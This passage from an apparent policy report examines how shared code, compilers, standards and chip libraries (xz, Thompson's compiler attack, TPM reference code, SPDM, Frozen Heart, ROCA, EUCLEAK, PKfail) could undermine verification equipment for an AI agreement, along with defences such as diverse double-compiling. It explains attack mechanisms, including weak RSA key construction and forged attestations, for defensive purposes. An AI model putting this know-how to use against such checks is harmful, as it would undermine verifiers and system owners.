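The affected editions were mostly ones that adopt new software quickly, for testing or for users who want the latest versions. The slower editions that companies tend to run on their servers were unaffected, probably because the backdoor was discovered before they adopted the new release. A verifier could get similar protection by running two devices on versions of different ages, so that a newly poisoned release reaches only one of them at first. But the older device would also get fixes late, and late fixes left systems exposed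 after Heartbleed.

Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had the bad release but were safe because they had never modified OpenSSH to work with systemd. They had not made that choice to defend against this attack, and a later change to their packages could have removed the protection.

Backdoored copies of xz were also still in circulation in August 2025, when the firmware security company Binarly found at least 35 system images containing them on Docker Hub, a public site for ready-to-run software. Debian maintained some of these images and declined to remove them because they were old development builds kept as a historical record.

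### How Andres Freund noticed

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was running Debian unstable on some machines when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems in liblzma. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.3 seconds before liblzma was updated and 0.8 seconds after. He at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the fault to the upstream project. He published his report on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first backdoored release.

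Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher. If the backdoor had run half a second faster and caused no memory errors, he would have had little reason to look. As Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli note in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used open-source projects. In tests, their automated check for new releases caught 83 per cent of backdoored releases and raised false alarms on 4.3 per cent of safe ones. They conclude that it would probably have prevented three real attacks from 2010 to 2021, but they do not include xz among them. A miss rate of 17 per cent is also high when a state can test its backdoor against the same tool beforehand.

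Distributors had to do more than remove the bad library, because they use xz to unpack the source code of many other programs before building them. A compromised copy on a build machine could in principle have altered those programs too. Debian stopped its build machines and reinstalled them. Ubuntu rebuilt all its packages because it could not rule out that other packages were affected.

### A compromise that reached AI software

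Attackers can steal a maintainer's credentials instead of spending years earning them. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. These versions collected passwords and keys from machines that installed them.

LiteLLM's developers believed that the attackers had obtained the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. The same group had compromised Trivy some days earlier. LiteLLM had tens of millions of downloads a month, but PyPI blocked the bad versions within hours, so they will have reached far fewer people. Trivy was not part of the finished library, so a list of LiteLLM's components would not have included it. Two AI products with no code in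 common could still both lose their credentials if they ran the same compromised scanner on their build machines.

### Thompson's compiler argument

The compiler influences the finished program more than any other build tool, and many apparently unrelated products use the same one. In 2015, developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, from local websites, perhaps because the official download was slow. These copies added malicious code to the apps built with them. Apple first acknowledged 25 infected apps, but the security firm FireEye counted more than 4,000.

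Replacing the altered tool with a clean copy and rebuilding the apps would solve that problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that survives such a rebuild even when the compiler's source code is clean. Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, built the argument in three steps.

He began with programs that print an exact copy of their own source code. These programs can contain any amount of other text, which they also print.

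Next he showed that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. Most compilers for the C language are written in C, so an existing compiler has to translate the source of the next one. Suppose a developer wants the compiler to recognise "\v" as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise this code, so the developer writes 11 into the source and compiles it. The new compiler translates "\v" as 11, so the developer can now replace the number in the source with "\v". Every later compiler will inherit the value 11 from the one before it, although the number is no longer in the source.

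Finally, Thompson used this to hide a backdoor. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password when it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and anyone who inspected the source and recompiled it would still get a compromised compiler.

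Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could equally have chosen other low-level tools or a processor's microcode, where such a flaw would be even harder to detect. (Chip design tools raise a similar problem, covered in a later section.) He credited an earlier US Air Force study with part of the idea. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson did carry out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

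Suppose two rival states write separate monitoring software and exchange source code for inspection. If both use the same compromised compiler, it can insert the same backdoor into both programs, and neither state will find the backdoor by inspecting the source code.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code, built under the same conditions, always gives the same file, bit for bit. Several parties can then build a program separately and compare the results. If one of them has tampered with its copy or has a compromised build machine, its file will differ from the others.

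Many builds fail this test for innocent reasons, such as recording the current time in the finished file. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the basic tools of the NixOS distribution from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. The xz package was reproducible on all 17 dates, but on 12 of them one or two other packages were not. One of these was the widely used compiler GCC, which failed consistently from 2017 to 2021.

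That result gives no protection against the xz attack. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Every party that built the bad release under the same conditions would have got the same backdoor, and their matching builds would have seemed to confirm that the release was safe.

#### Comparing the archive with the repository

The parties could instead compare the archive with the public repository. With xz, this would have shown the altered build file, but only as one of several differences, most of them harmless. Malka therefore proposes building the program from each source and comparing the finished files. Extra manuals and convenience files in the archive should not change the finished library, so a mismatch would be suspicious.

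He tried this on the bad release, and at first the two libraries were identical because the backdoor was made for Debian and Fedora systems and stayed inactive when NixOS built the package. After he changed the build settings to activate it, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger than the one from the repository. The method can therefore expose this kind of attack, but only if the test build resembles the build the attacker is targeting. Parties who check verification equipment this way should use the exact settings that produced the software on the devices.

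It also requires a public repository and a known link from it to the product. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on most. Only ten used an archive generated automatically from the repository, and for nine they could not determine where the code came from. The rest relied on separately made archives or other distribution channels. Some projects have since established this link. Arch switched to building xz directly from the repository the day before Freund's public report, and the database project PostgreSQL makes its archives reproducible, so anyone can check that they match the source.

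A patient attacker could respond by putting the whole backdoor into the repository. Both builds would then include it, so comparing them would not reveal it. Reviewers would have a better chance of seeing the code, though they had missed the parts of the xz backdoor that were in the repository. As a further barrier, *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests restricting each stage of a build to the files it should need. The paper argues that this would have kept the xz backdoor out of the finished library.

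### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem either. If all parties rebuild a program with the same compromised compiler, they all get the same compromised file. Wheeler's reply to Thompson, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler, T, alongside the suspect compiler, A, and A's published source code, *s*.

1. Compile *s* with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows that A can reproduce itself, but not that it is honest.
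2. Compile *s* with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code will probably look different from A's, because T translates in its own way. But if *s* really is A's source, B should behave exactly as A does.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with B, to get C. Since B should behave like A, C should be identical to A, bit for bit.

If C and A match, A contains nothing that isn't in its source. If they differ, either A has hidden content or one of the test's assumptions is wrong. A cannot affect the result, because steps 2 and 3 never run it.

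The method assumes that compilation is deterministic and that T can handle everything in *s*. T must not contain a backdoor that affects the result in the same way as one in A, but it may be slow or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) gives a formal proof and applies the method to four compilers, including one with a deliberate backdoor. The test on GCC, another of the four, shows that the method works on a large compiler in everyday use.

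Diverse double-compiling would not have caught the xz backdoor. The attack did not alter the compiler, so the compiler would have passed the test. Wheeler notes that the method only shows that a program matches its source, which may itself be malicious. Parties that want protection against both compiler attacks and attacks like the xz backdoor need to check the compiler, compare the release archive with the repository, and review the source.

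Diverse double-compiling suits rivals because each can use its own compiler as T, so they need not agree on one that both trust. If both tests reproduce A exactly, a backdoor hidden in A could have escaped detection only if both rivals' compilers contained a matching one. Wheeler also points out that a trusted organisation could run the test and publish only digital fingerprints of the source and the finished program, so a vendor would not have to make its source public.

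However, the two compilers also need to be independent. Wheeler recommends a T with a completely different implementation, ideally one that no version of A has ever compiled. Many vendors' compilers build on the open-source projects GCC or LLVM, so compilers from rival states could easily have the same origin. An older compiler with a separate history would be safer, preferably from original media, since an attacker could have altered an online copy. Another option is to start from a program small enough to read in full and build ever more capable tools from it, up to a modern compiler. Malka reports that developers of the Guix distribution have reduced this starting program to 357 bytes. Experts from both sides could inspect it together.

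## Shared reference code and standards

Two vendors can use different libraries, maintainers and compilers and still follow the same standard. They often have to, because a network card from one company has to work in a server from another. Many standards come with a reference implementation, and vendors copy parts of it into their products. A single mistake in the standard or its reference code can therefore end up in rival products.

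### Why vendors copy a standard's sample code

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or software that does the same job, used in attestation. It stores keys, records which software a computer has started, and can sign that record for someone elsewhere to check. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, publishes reference code to help vendors adopt the standard. Vendors who copy the code don't have to write their own program from a long technical document, and their products are more likely to work with other vendors' equipment.

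Compatibility was also the reason for sharing code for SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol that hardware components use to attest to one another. Yao and Bellock's *libspdm* reports that Yao, of Intel, started the code in May 2020 and donated it to the standards body DMTF in early 2021 so that different makers' devices would work together. Writing the code also improved the standard. About 90 issues filed against the standard refer to this code, and some led to clarifications, such as which byte order signatures use. A vendor working alone might have guessed the order wrongly and built a device that rejected other vendors' valid signatures.

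Errors in shared code and errors in a shared specification need different remedies. Suppose a standard defines how a power sensor reports its readings. If the standard's sample code fails to check the length of incoming messages, a vendor who writes new code from the text of the standard will not inherit that mistake, though they may make others. But if the standard doesn't require a date on each reading, a prover could pass off an old reading as a new one. Every device that follows the standard correctly could then have this weakness, even if its code is original.

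### Two memory errors in the TPM code

Windows 11, released in October 2021, requires a TPM. Virtualisation software, which lets one computer run several simulated ones, therefore had to provide a TPM in software. The security company Quarkslab examined these software TPMs and found two flaws, which became public in February 2023. One let an attacker read two bytes beyond the end of a command to the TPM, and the other allowed overwriting two bytes there. An attacker inside a simulated computer might have used these flaws to break out and take over the real machine.

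Both flaws came from the reference code, and every virtualisation product that Quarkslab tested contained them: Microsoft's Hyper-V, VMware Workstation, and libtpms, an open-source library that the rival products QEMU and VirtualBox both use. Google's cloud service was probably vulnerable too, since the core of its software TPM came from IBM code. That code had been in IBM's releases since at least March 2017, and IBM's developers had extracted it automatically from the TPM specification, which includes the reference code. A vendor could therefore copy the faulty code straight from the official standard and think of it as part of the rules.

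The danger of the flaw varied between products. Each product set aside memory for commands in its own way, so the two overwritten bytes might be unused in one product and important in another. Microsoft rated the risk to its Azure servers as low because it had found no reliable way to exploit such a small error. Quarkslab was more concerned, and pointed out that its own researchers had once taken control of a Google security chip by overwriting a single byte.

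#### What encrypted firmware concealed

Physical TPM chips were much harder to assess. Quarkslab confirmed the flaw in a chip from the Taiwanese company Nuvoton; the chip stopped responding to commands until someone restarted the computer. But the researchers couldn't watch a chip's firmware run, and the few firmware updates they tried to analyse were encrypted, so they could only say that any TPM based on the reference code was probably vulnerable.

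For most other chips, they had to rely on the vendors' statements. Infineon and STMicroelectronics replied that their products were not affected. Nuvoton said in December 2022 that its current firmware was safe, then published a security notice for one of its chips in March 2023. These statements may be accurate, but an outsider could not check them. A verifier would likewise need the vendors' source code or decrypted firmware to find out whether two rival TPM chips shared code.

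#### Too many people to keep a secret

When vendors share a flaw, many of them have to be told about it before the public is. Quarkslab reported the flaws in November 2022, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) passed the report on to other companies. The number of vendors with access rose from 43 to more than 1,600 in a day. Three days later, someone noticed that details had appeared on the public website of a Linux distribution based in China. Google had also put a fix in a public code repository on 1 December. The official announcement came almost three months after both leaks.

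Such a delay is awkward for an arms-control agreement because the prover's suppliers could learn of a flaw in monitoring equipment months before the verifier does, and a government could ask those suppliers to share what they know. The verifier could reduce this risk by insisting on joining the early-notification group for every standard its equipment follows.

### The 2025 flaw and its vendors

A third flaw in the TPM reference code, CVE-2025-2884, became public in June 2025. A missing check in a signing function could let an attacker read secrets from the TPM's memory or make the TPM unavailable. The CERT Coordination Center's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) lists AMD, Infineon and Qualcomm among the vendors with affected products.

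Other companies appear only in separate notices. Intel (2025) named two kinds of its firmware, PTT and SPS, and Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) linked the flaw to the reference code. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) lists Windows 11 updates from October 2025 that fix the flaw. Siemens (2026) announced a new hardware version of one product. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* gives the longest list of products.

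| Vendor | What was affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | TPM firmware in many Ryzen, Athlon and Threadripper processors | New firmware, released to computer makers between September 2024 and July 2025 |
| Infineon | Several lines of separate TPM chips | New firmware |
| Intel | Some PTT and SPS firmware; Intel expected only a temporary loss of service | New firmware |
| Qualcomm | Confirmed without naming products | None stated |
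| Microsoft | Windows 11 | Updates in October 2025 |
| Siemens | CN 4100 | New hardware version |

The open-source library libtpms had a closely related, separately catalogued flaw that also affected Red Hat, Gentoo and Proxmox. American, German and open-source products thus shared a weakness in the part meant to prove they were trustworthy.

The published lists do not reliably show how far the code has spread. The CERT Coordination Center names 92 organisations and lists the status of 75 as unknown, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo. Intel and Microsoft are also listed as unknown, although both released fixes. Infineon's confirmation is dated 30 October 2025, almost five months after the flaw became public. Some companies may not know whether their products are affected. Insyde, which makes start-up firmware for computers, said that its own code was safe but that it could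 not speak for TPM firmware supplied by chip makers.

Infineon had reported that the 2023 flaws did not affect its chips, but the 2025 flaw affected several of those product lines. The earlier result might have misled a buyer into concluding that Infineon did not use the reference code. A vendor can rewrite one function and copy another, so an auditor has to compare the code function by function. Two smaller vendors, Absolute Software and eCosCentric, were unaffected because they did not use the faulty function, which also suggests that the mistake was in the code and not in the rules of the standard.

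### Reference-code flaws that allow forged attestations

The flaws from 2023 and 2025 endangered a TPM's memory, but two more from August 2026 directly affect verification. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) warns that both can lead to forged attestations. A TPM's certificate for a key is supposed to mean that the key is protected inside that TPM. The first flaw, CVE-2026-6726, allows a TPM to certify a key that somebody holds outside it. That person can then sign false statements about what the computer is running. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), this flaw was present in every revision of the reference code through the 2025 revision. The second flaw, CVE-2026-6727, can reveal secrets encrypted for the TPM.

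Exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the machine, which gives a company some protection against outside hackers. Under an AI agreement, however, the prover may own and run the machine that the verifier wants to check, and would then already have this access.

AMD and Intel both confirmed that the two flaws affected them. A verifier who compared attestations from an AMD server and an Intel server, each using the TPM built into its processor's firmware, could have received forgeries from both. The servers might also have separate TPM chips, but it is often unclear whether these were safe. The CERT Coordination Center lists the status of 31 of 37 organisations as unknown, including Infineon, Nuvoton and the Chinese TPM maker Nations Technologies. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers mostly desktop and laptop processors, along with two lines of EPYC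 server processors and several embedded ones. It also includes the Ryzen AI 300 series, whose firmware TPM was not affected by the 2025 flaw.

#### How libtpms escaped

The libtpms library started from the same reference code, but neither flaw affected its usual builds. Its maintainer had already removed the cause of the first flaw while fixing a different problem, reported in August 2021 (Suckevicz, 2021, *CVE-2021-3746 libtpms*). The second flaw was in the reference code's own decryption routine, which libtpms normally replaces with OpenSSL's. A product can thus become more independent of the reference code through years of small changes, though libtpms did so partly by depending on OpenSSL instead.

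This also means that a public fix existed for five years before the standard's developers corrected their own code. Anyone who compared the two versions in that time could have noticed the difference and worked out that other TPMs were still vulnerable. A state looking for flaws to exploit would have good reason to make such comparisons. A verifier should make them too, by checking every fix in one descendant of the reference code against all the others.

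#### What a verifier can do before the chips are fixed

Repairs to TPMs spread slowly. As the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) explains, the TPM vendor has to write the new firmware, and the computer maker often has to supply a way to install it. The owner's software may then install the firmware and report the result, but the verifier has no reason to believe that report. Some TPMs also let the owner return to the old firmware later, so the guidance recommends repeating the check as often as practical.

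In the meantime, verifiers can protect themselves by changing how they do attestation. For the first flaw, the guidance recommends a newer attestation procedure and a comparison of two name fields in the TPM's statement, which match only if the key is outside the TPM. For the second, it suggests moving to a different type of key or setting a time limit. A time limit helps because an attacker needs about one decryption attempt for each bit of the secret. If the fastest affected TPM takes 0.1 seconds per attempt, a limit of 100 seconds allows only 1,000 attempts, fewer than half the number needed for a typical 2,048-bit message.

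A verifier can set a time limit on its own, but the newer procedure and the different type of key also need the prover's machine to take part. None of these measures is likely to be in place until someone discloses the flaw, so a rival who keeps it secret can still exploit it.

### SPDM: a gap in the standard

The TPM flaws were mistakes in code, so a vendor who wrote a TPM from scratch could have avoided them. A flaw in SPDM was harder to avoid because the standard itself permitted it. SPDM lets the parts of a computer check each other's identity and firmware and then communicate privately. Broadcom, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA support it. It is important in confidential computing, which protects a program and its data even from the machine's owner. Intel and NVIDIA both use it for this.

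Two devices can start an SPDM session in one of three modes. They can use certificates signed by a trusted authority, public keys that each received during manufacture, or a secret key that both already hold. An earlier study had proved each mode secure separately. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) then modelled version 1.2 of the protocol as a whole, using Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a given property and may find a counterexample if it doesn't. The full model needed 71 rules, while each earlier model needed between 22 and 41.

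The researchers expected to confirm that the combination was secure, but they used Tamarin and found a critical failure. In the mode based on a shared secret key, a successful session is supposed to prove that both sides hold the key. But an attacker on the network who held no keys could make a device accept a session as authenticated, and would then know the keys protecting it. The resulting CVE entry has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

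The problem arose because SPDM 1.2 lacked a state machine, a description of the stages a device can be in and the messages it may accept at each one. Standards for protocols like this often include one. SPDM 1.2 described the individual messages and some conditions for using them, but did not require devices to check that a session finished in the mode in which it started. Each mode was safe on its own, so studying them one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

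#### Was it the standard or the code?

The failure was present in the official C library, libspdm, from version 1.0.0 in December 2021 to version 2.3.1 in January 2023. It was also present in a Rust implementation. These were the only two implementations supporting the shared-key mode that the researchers could obtain.

Two implementations are a small sample, and they may not have been fully independent. Cremers and colleagues describe the Rust program as an implementation of libspdm, so its developers could have followed the logic of the C code. The stronger evidence comes from the text of the standard, which the researchers checked and found to allow the failure. A team that had never seen libspdm could have followed the standard faithfully and still built a vulnerable device. A careful team might have added the missing check anyway, so a rewrite could have helped, but not reliably.

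The failure affected only devices that supported the shared-key mode alongside another mode, so a product that used SPDM was not necessarily vulnerable.

Yao and Bellock list the checks on libspdm, which include random inputs, automated code analysis, formal verification and attempts by Intel and NVIDIA to break it. The library has still had two catalogued vulnerabilities. One was this authentication failure, and the other came from code whose behaviour the C language does not define. Rewriting the library in another language would probably have removed the undefined behaviour but could easily have kept the authentication failure.

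#### The repair and its proof

Cremers and colleagues recommended that the standard specify which steps may follow one another in each mode. They also proposed a small change to libspdm, which already had a setting that recorded whether a session used a shared secret key. A device would now check that setting before accepting the final message. DMTF corrected both the standard and the library, releasing the patch about two months after the report. The Rust implementation also adopted the fix.

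The researchers then added the repair to their model and proved four properties:

- the device that answers a request is the one it claims to be
- reports about its firmware and settings arrive unaltered
- both sides authenticate each other in all three modes
- the secret that protects a new session stays secret in all three modes

Tamarin completed these proofs, including the intermediate results they needed, in under three hours. Building and analysing the model took three to four months of one person's work. That is little effort for a protocol that so many vendors share, and the parties to an AI agreement could do the same for each protocol in their equipment.

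The proof covers a model of the standard, so it does not rule out mistakes in a particular vendor's code. It also assumes that the underlying encryption is perfect. Cremers and colleagues report that the standard still has several weaknesses. For example, vendors can add their own requests to the protocol, and a badly designed one could break most of the guarantees.

Proofs can also miss the same problems as the design they check. Tamarin found the failure because the researchers modelled every step that the standard allowed. Many tools encourage a simpler model, in which each mode is a fixed sequence of messages. Cremers and colleagues note that such a model would have missed the failure, because it assumes the rule that the standard left out. If rival parties each commission a proof of the same protocol, they should therefore compare the models' assumptions as well as the results.

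### Which projects use libspdm

The reference library has spread well beyond the standards body. DMTF's *libspdm* names these projects that include it or can build with it:

- NVIDIA's open-source driver for its graphics processors on Linux
- EDK II, the start-up firmware project
- QEMU, the virtualisation software
- TF-RMM, reference code for Arm's version of confidential computing
- wolfSSL, an encryption library
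- OpenBMC, firmware for the controllers that manage servers remotely (planned)

The libspdm library relies on another shared library for encryption, either OpenSSL or Mbed TLS. Two products that use libspdm can therefore have different encryption code but the same protocol code.

Products from rival states could also share libspdm. The library supports both Chinese and American encryption standards, and developers can build it for LoongArch, a Chinese processor design. An American device and a Chinese one could therefore use different encryption methods, different processors and entirely separate suppliers, yet both handle attestation with libspdm. There is no public evidence of such a pair in verification equipment, but it is technically possible.

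DMTF's program for checking whether a device answers SPDM requests correctly is itself built with libspdm. If the library's developers have misread the standard, a device with the same misreading could pass the test, while a device that follows the standard might fail. DMTF lists two independent implementations that developers can use for compatibility testing, spdm-rs and one from Intel. A verifier could test each device against an implementation that the device doesn't contain, and treat any disagreement as a reason to reread the standard.

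### Frozen Heart: errors from a published description

Cryptographers often publish new methods in research papers, which programmers follow as they would a standard. This has caused problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover might use one to show that an AI model passed a test without handing over the model. The verifier depends on soundness, the property that nobody can produce a convincing proof of a false statement.

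In many basic designs, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. Most practical systems avoid this exchange by using the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover calculates the challenges from a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint has to cover all the public information in the statement. If it leaves something out, the prover has some freedom to change the statement afterwards, and soundness can fail.

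In April 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that several proof libraries contained this kind of mistake, and named the flaws Frozen Heart. The flaws affected implementations of three proof systems: Girault's proof, Bulletproofs and PlonK. A dishonest prover could have forged proofs that these libraries would accept.

For Bulletproofs, the mistake came from the original research paper, which recommended an unsafe way of calculating the challenges. The affected libraries included one in Go, one in Rust and one in Haskell. A search for copied code would have found little in common between them, and their developers could reasonably have believed they were following expert advice. Programmers made the same mistake in the other two proof systems without a common faulty text, perhaps because clear guidance on the technique was scarce.

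If two verifying states had each written their own Bulletproofs checker from that paper, both checkers could have accepted forged proofs. To find such an overlap, the states would have to exchange lists of the papers, standards and editions their programmers had followed, and check each for later corrections.

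## Licensed chip designs and firmware

Chip makers also reuse one another's work, and customers can see much less of it than they can of a software library. One chip may combine circuits from several companies, and competing chips often contain the same circuits. Computer makers license much of the firmware that starts and manages their machines from a few suppliers.

### How a chip is assembled

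Designers write an IP core as code that specifies what the circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. They license either this code or a finished layout, which maps the transistors and wires for one manufacturing process. The chip maker connects the licensed cores to its own circuits. Design tools turn the combined code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, and a factory makes the chip.

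| Party | What it can usually inspect |
|---|---|
| Core designer | All of the core's code, but not the chips that customers build with it |
| Chip maker licensing code | The code, unless the licensor has encrypted it so that only design tools can read it |
| Chip maker licensing a layout | The layout, a simulation model and a manual |
| Design tool company | Its own tool, but not the customer's design |
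| Factory | The complete layout, but not the code it came from |
| Equipment maker and final buyer | The packaged chip and its documentation |

The chip maker has the most complete view of a chip's design, but even it may have to use some licensed cores without verifying them. Licences are often confidential, so two rivals may not know that they have licensed the same core.

The design tools pose the same problem as Thompson's compiler, since a compromised tool could add a circuit that appears nowhere in the code. A few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of these tools, so competing chips may have been designed with the same one. Chip makers routinely run a program that checks whether the gates do what the code describes. Using a checker from a different company than the design tool gives some protection, much as a second compiler does in Wheeler's test, but it won't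 find a backdoor already in the licensed code.

Nobody can rewire a chip after manufacture. Some chips keep the first instructions they run in read-only memory, and store keys or settings in fuses that the manufacturer can set only once. A firmware update can sometimes avoid a faulty circuit, but the chip then runs slower or loses features. An update can do little about a flaw in the first instructions, because they run before it loads.

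### ROCA: weak keys under many brands

The German company Infineon makes security chips and supplies a cryptographic library for customers who don't want to write their own. Other companies built the chips and library into smart cards, identity cards and login tokens, and Infineon used them in its own TPMs. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that the library generated weak keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier.

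An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the method is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from it. Infineon's library, probably to save time, built each prime from a formula:

*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

*M* is the product of the first few dozen primes (or more, for longer keys), and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62. The library therefore chose from about 2⁹⁹ possible primes instead of 2²⁵⁶.

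Don Coppersmith's algorithm can recover a prime from half of its bits. Guessing *a* correctly supplies those bits, but there are far too many values to try. *M* was much larger than the algorithm needed, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of *M*, which left few enough guesses to be practical. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key on rented servers would cost at most $76, and a 2,048-bit key at most about $40,000. The average cost would be half the maximum in each case. The method could not break 4,096-bit keys in any realistic time.

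#### Finding the library from its keys

The researchers worked out the formula without seeing the library's code, using statistical patterns in keys that the chips had produced. The library's public keys are also recognizable, because dividing the public number by *M* gives a remainder that is a power of 65537, which almost never happens with other keys. A laptop can test for this in microseconds, so the researchers could search large collections of keys for ones the library had made.

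| Collection | Size | Keys or devices with the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (55%) |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 | 4,414 (100%) |
| Laptops with TPMs | 41 | 10 (24%) |
| Programmable smart cards | 25 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 13 | 0 |
| Email encryption keys (PGP) | About 9 million | 2,892 |
| Login keys of GitHub developers | 4.7 million | 447 |
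| Website certificates | Over 100 million | 15 |

Only some of these keys were short enough to break, including about a third of the email keys. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

A chip's brand did not reliably show whether a product was affected. Six of the payment cards had Infineon chips but no weak keys, because their makers had not used the library's key generator. Most of the 15 website keys had the fingerprint but differed in another detail from keys made by Infineon's cards and TPMs. The researchers suspected that somebody had written a separate program using the same formula, which a search for Infineon's chips or code would have missed.

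For a verifier, the TPMs are the most worrying result, because anyone who broke a TPM's attestation key could forge its attestations, and a state could easily afford the $40,000. Many smart cards stored the library in read-only memory, so their owners could not repair it, though they could sometimes generate a key elsewhere and import it. *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates.

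Devices with the faulty library had passed security certification under both the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard and the international Common Criteria scheme, the latter at level EAL 5+. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon provided the library without its source code, even for certification.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports another flaw in Infineon's library, in its code for the signature method ECDSA. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the signer's private key. The library put the secret number through a series of divisions that took slightly longer for some values than for others. A probe held over the chip could detect these differences in its electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random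 number was short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

The attacker has to open the device and measure it for a few minutes. Roche then needed about a day to recover the key, and expected that better software would cut this to less than an hour. Because the attacker needs physical access, the risk is small for most owners of a login token, but a prover might have a monitoring device in its own data centre for years.

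The evidence differs between products:

| Product | Evidence |
|---|---|
| YubiKey 5 login tokens with firmware before 5.7 | Roche recovered keys from one model; Yubico confirmed that the whole series was affected |
| Feitian A22 smart card | Roche recovered the key |
| Infineon Optiga Trust M security chip | Roche measured the same timing differences |
| Infineon Optiga TPM | Roche saw a similar signal and considered it vulnerable |

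Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists other affected products, including older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a device that protects keys on servers. Some passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars may also be affected, but Roche did not test any.

Feitian is a Chinese company and Yubico is Swedish. Roche began with the Feitian card because he could load his own programs onto it, then used what he learned to attack the YubiKey. A state could attack a monitoring device the same way, by first buying an ordinary product that contains the same library and practising on it.

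The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. It was apparently present in four generations of Infineon chips, even though the company switched from its own processor design to licensed Arm cores during that time. According to the certificates, one German laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of these evaluations, so they were much weaker evidence than 80 reviews by unrelated experts would have been. Roche writes that such laboratories see the source code, which conflicts with the account by Nemec and colleagues unless Infineon's practice had changed. If Roche is right, the evaluators missed the flaw even with access to the code.

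Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche reported the flaw, and released the new firmware in May 2024. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot install it. Feitian told Roche that its current products with Infineon chips use Feitian's own library, and his measurements of one product partly supported this claim. Large card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA also usually write their own libraries. An auditor who finds the same Infineon chip in two products therefore has to check whose library each one runs.

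### Start-up and remote-management firmware

Computer makers usually license the base of their start-up firmware from a specialist, mainly AMI, Insyde or Phoenix. The specialist builds on reference code from chip makers and the open-source EDK II project. A contract manufacturer may then adapt the firmware for a particular model. An archive posted online in 2022 contained all of these layers for one family of computers. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that it included Intel's reference code, Insyde's firmware and Lenovo's additions.

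Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators can restart or repair the machine remotely. AMI licenses firmware for these controllers too, so a server's start-up firmware and its controller's firmware can both come from AMI. When they do, they are not fully independent sources of evidence about the machine.

#### PKfail: a test key in finished products

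Secure Boot is a feature of start-up firmware that refuses to run programs without an approved signature. The Platform Key is at the top of its chain of approvals. Anyone with the private half of this key and privileged access to the computer can approve their own program, which then runs before the operating system and can alter it.

AMI gave its customers test keys for trying out the firmware during development. The keys' certificates were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and each computer maker was supposed to replace the keys before selling its machines, but many did not. Somebody, apparently an employee of a contract manufacturer, then posted source code on GitHub that included the private half of one key, in a file with a four-character password.

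Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports a search of tens of thousands of firmware images. More than 10 per cent contained a test key, and these images dated from May 2012 to June 2024 and covered almost 850 devices. There were 22 different test keys, but the leaked one alone was in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, including gaming laptops and server motherboards. An attacker with that key could defeat Secure Boot on devices from American, Chinese, Japanese and Taiwanese brands without finding an error in their code.

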